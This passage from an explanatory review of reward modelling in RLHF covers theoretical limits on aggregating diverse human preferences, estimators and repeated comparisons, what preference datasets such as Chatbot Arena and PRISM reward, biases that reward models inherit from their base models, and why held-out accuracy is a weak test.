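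For example, if β is 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. The exact lower bound on distortion is then 2.53, so in some populations no method can guarantee more than 39% of the achievable average utility. Standard training does worse still if the developer pairs answers so that one depends on the other. Its distortion then has no upper limit for a given β.

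Information is lost because the logistic function is curved. If the chance of picking A rose linearly with the difference in utility, the vote share would reveal the average difference exactly.

These bounds describe worst cases, and nobody has established how close real populations come to them. A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result in a particular case. In the example with three replies, Nash learning always gives reply A, even when B has the higher average utility. The bounds also assume that people make fewer errors as the stakes rise, which Whitfill and Slocum's spelling example calls into question.

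### The case that common data avoid the failures

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reward models work well in practice if training can rank the majority's favorite second. They answer that developers usually pay for only one judgment of each pair of answers. If every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, each win rate is either 0% or 100%, and an answer that beats all the others has the most wins. The researchers prove that the reward model then ranks such an answer first.

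The proof is correct, but each "majority" in it is a single person's label. Suppose three people, drawn at random from the population in the worked case, each judge one pair. The secular reply, B, wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, A wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. The labels therefore make B the winner more often than A, although most of the population prefers A to B. The theorem guarantees that the reward model follows the labels, even when they disagree with the majority of the population.

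A neural network also learns from many similar prompts at once, so it may average different people's labels even when each prompt has only one label. Xiao and colleagues call the favorable result "largely incidental" because it comes from developers saving money on labels.

For developers who collect several labels per pair, they recommend keeping only the majority's choice. A then has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. But this method treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority, which discards one of the few clues to how strong a preference is. It still gives no winner when the majorities form an evenly balanced cycle.

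### Estimators for people who differ

The sign estimator from Aouad and colleagues uses a similar idea. Ordinary training penalizes a reward model according to how confidently it predicts each label incorrectly. The sign estimator counts only how many labels the model predicts incorrectly, so it favors scores that match the majority on each pair.

Majority choices recover the order of average utilities if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that people are as likely to value an answer a given amount above the average as below it. When two answers have the same average utility, symmetry makes the vote split evenly. Raising one answer's average then moves the vote in its favor, so the majority prefers the answer with the higher average.

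In a test with simulated personas calibrated to real users, the sign estimator ranked options differently from the population's average preferences in 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for ordinary training. This is encouraging because the test didn't assume symmetry. But the method can't fix the researchers' 70/30 example. It would also pick A, because A wins a majority, however much the minority cared.

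Aouad and colleagues also explain how ordinary training weights people. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve, each person's tastes get a weight equal to the average of p(1 − p), where p is their chance of picking the first answer in a pair. For a single pair, p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the person is torn and about 0.01 when they pick the same answer 99% of the time. The researchers conclude that training ignores the people with the strongest preferences, but their formula seems to imply only that a person's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger. Doubling very strong tastes roughly halves their weight, so someone who cares enormously has about as much influence as someone who cares a lot.

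Another approach is to collect more information about each person. Shirali and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, learn average utility from anonymous comparisons, but can correct for this approximately with a second comparison from the same person. They also found that with feedback from every type of person on every pair, methods that train the language model directly can find the right answer, but only by discarding the pairs on which types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more resources.

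#### How many repeats are enough

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how often each person would have to repeat the same comparison. One of their methods uses a series for the difference in utility, here in Bradley-Terry units:

log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

In these terms, p² is the chance that the person picks A twice in a row, p³ is the chance of three times in a row, and so on. For someone who picks A 80% of the time, the true difference is 1.39. One comparison supplies only the first term, 0.6. Two comparisons bring the expected estimate to 0.9, and four bring it to 1.17. Single comparisons therefore understate strong preferences, which is why the 30% minority loses.

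The number of repeats needed grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that matters, so cutting Δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only about doubles the number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better, and that averaging standard estimates for each person can require far more repeats, growing with 1/Δ². One of their methods stops at a random point. In simulations, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task, although a few people had to answer many more times.

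Existing data rarely contain such repeats. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and one user's votes could be about different questions. The theory also treats repeated answers as independent, which they may not be if people remember their earlier ones.

### What preference datasets reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of answers. When the team shuffled these pairs together as if they were separate judgments, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging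 their losses, so that a long ranking didn't count for more than a short one.

Labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of pairs. A second group, who had passed no screening test and produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. The instructions were also a source of hidden context. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but in the final evaluations they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers said were what they really cared about.

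*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding what seven preference datasets reward. The researchers trained a small network to break down the differences between paired answers into 32 recurring features, such as whether an answer uses emojis. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length. On average, predictions based on these features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

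| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Anthropic's dataset | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
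| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

Across datasets, people generally preferred direct answers and structured formatting. Flippant jokes, however, helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's dataset. A developer who mixes these datasets trains one reward model on conflicting standards, and which standard prevails depends partly on how many comparisons each dataset contributes.

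Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason for the 34-point penalty, because three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability usually had little to do with the question. A person who wants a cheap hotel may reject an eco-friendly one without objecting to eco-friendly hotels in general. The method finds correlations, so it can't establish why people chose as they did, though a reward model can learn a correlation whatever its cause.

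The datasets also differ in which preferences they can measure. Paired answers in PRISM often differed in tone or in whether they engaged with the question, while those in Community Alignment, which were deliberately varied, differed more in content.

Community Alignment's annotators differed most over formatting. An estimated 18% preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, while most preferred lists. Learning each person's formatting preference from up to 16 of their conversations made predictions of their other choices slightly more accurate. A single score shared by all annotators rewards lists even for those who prefer paragraphs.

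### Whether trained reward models agree

A reward model's scores can reflect the language model it was built on as well as the choices it was trained on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 10 leading open reward models using word lists that psychologists had validated, and found lasting differences that came from the underlying language model. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favored words about agency (roughly, achievement and independence), while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about communion (warmth and connection with others). The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and the researchers traced it to the word probabilities of the original language models.

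So when the choices leave something open, the base model can supply an answer, and the score doesn't show which part came from people. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, a 2025 study, raises the same concern. Ten reward models scored every single-token answer in their vocabularies to a question about values, and models with similar training differed considerably. Movva and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far results from a question like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" apply to ordinary prompts. The comparison by Christian and colleagues is better evidence about the cause because it held the preference data fixed.

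Rewording also tests whether a reward model prefers an answer for its meaning, because that preference should survive a paraphrase. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs to leading reward models in ways that should not have changed which answer was better. Even small changes reduced accuracy substantially, sometimes to well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the drop in accuracy by about half on RewardBench's hard chat questions, and it also helped with other kinds of alteration. Some of the fragility therefore comes from how the models are trained, not from the choices themselves.

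*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined social bias in five reward models and compared benchmark scores across a wider pool of 27 models. It concluded that a better benchmark score doesn't always come with less bias.

### What accuracy on new choices can't establish

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out choices, which are comparisons from the same dataset that they left out of training. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of held-out choices by the labelers who supplied their training data. This is clearly better than guessing, but it's hard to say how good it is, because the best possible accuracy depends on how the labelers' disagreements were spread across pairs. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they split to the same degree on every pair, that rate implies splits of about 84 to 16, and a model that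 always predicted the majority choice would be right 84% of the time. If they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the same model would be right only 72.6% of the time.

Accuracy also can't distinguish two groups with fixed, opposing preferences from people who change their minds from day to day, because both can produce the same vote. It doesn't measure how strong preferences are either, so it barely changed when Wu's corrupted labels halved a reward model's margins.

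The larger problem is that held-out choices share the quirks of the training data. Penalizing any mention of sustainability helps a reward model predict Community Alignment's held-out picks, but the same model could give a low score to a good answer about solar panels when the user had asked about them.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It got 8.9% right, when guessing would have got 25%. The model had presumably learned the voters' dislike of refusals, which would raise its accuracy on held-out votes from the same site. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 training examples where this dislike was most relevant, the safety score rose to 46.2%, and performance on the other questions stayed about the same. The reversed labels reflect the researchers' judgment of what the voters should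 have picked.

Testing a reward model on people whose choices weren't used to train it is more informative. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the fifth, so the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular labelers. But all five groups had followed the same instructions and passed the same screening test, which selected for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers. The small drop between such similar groups doesn't show how well the scores would predict the choices of bereaved people who hadn't been screened this way.
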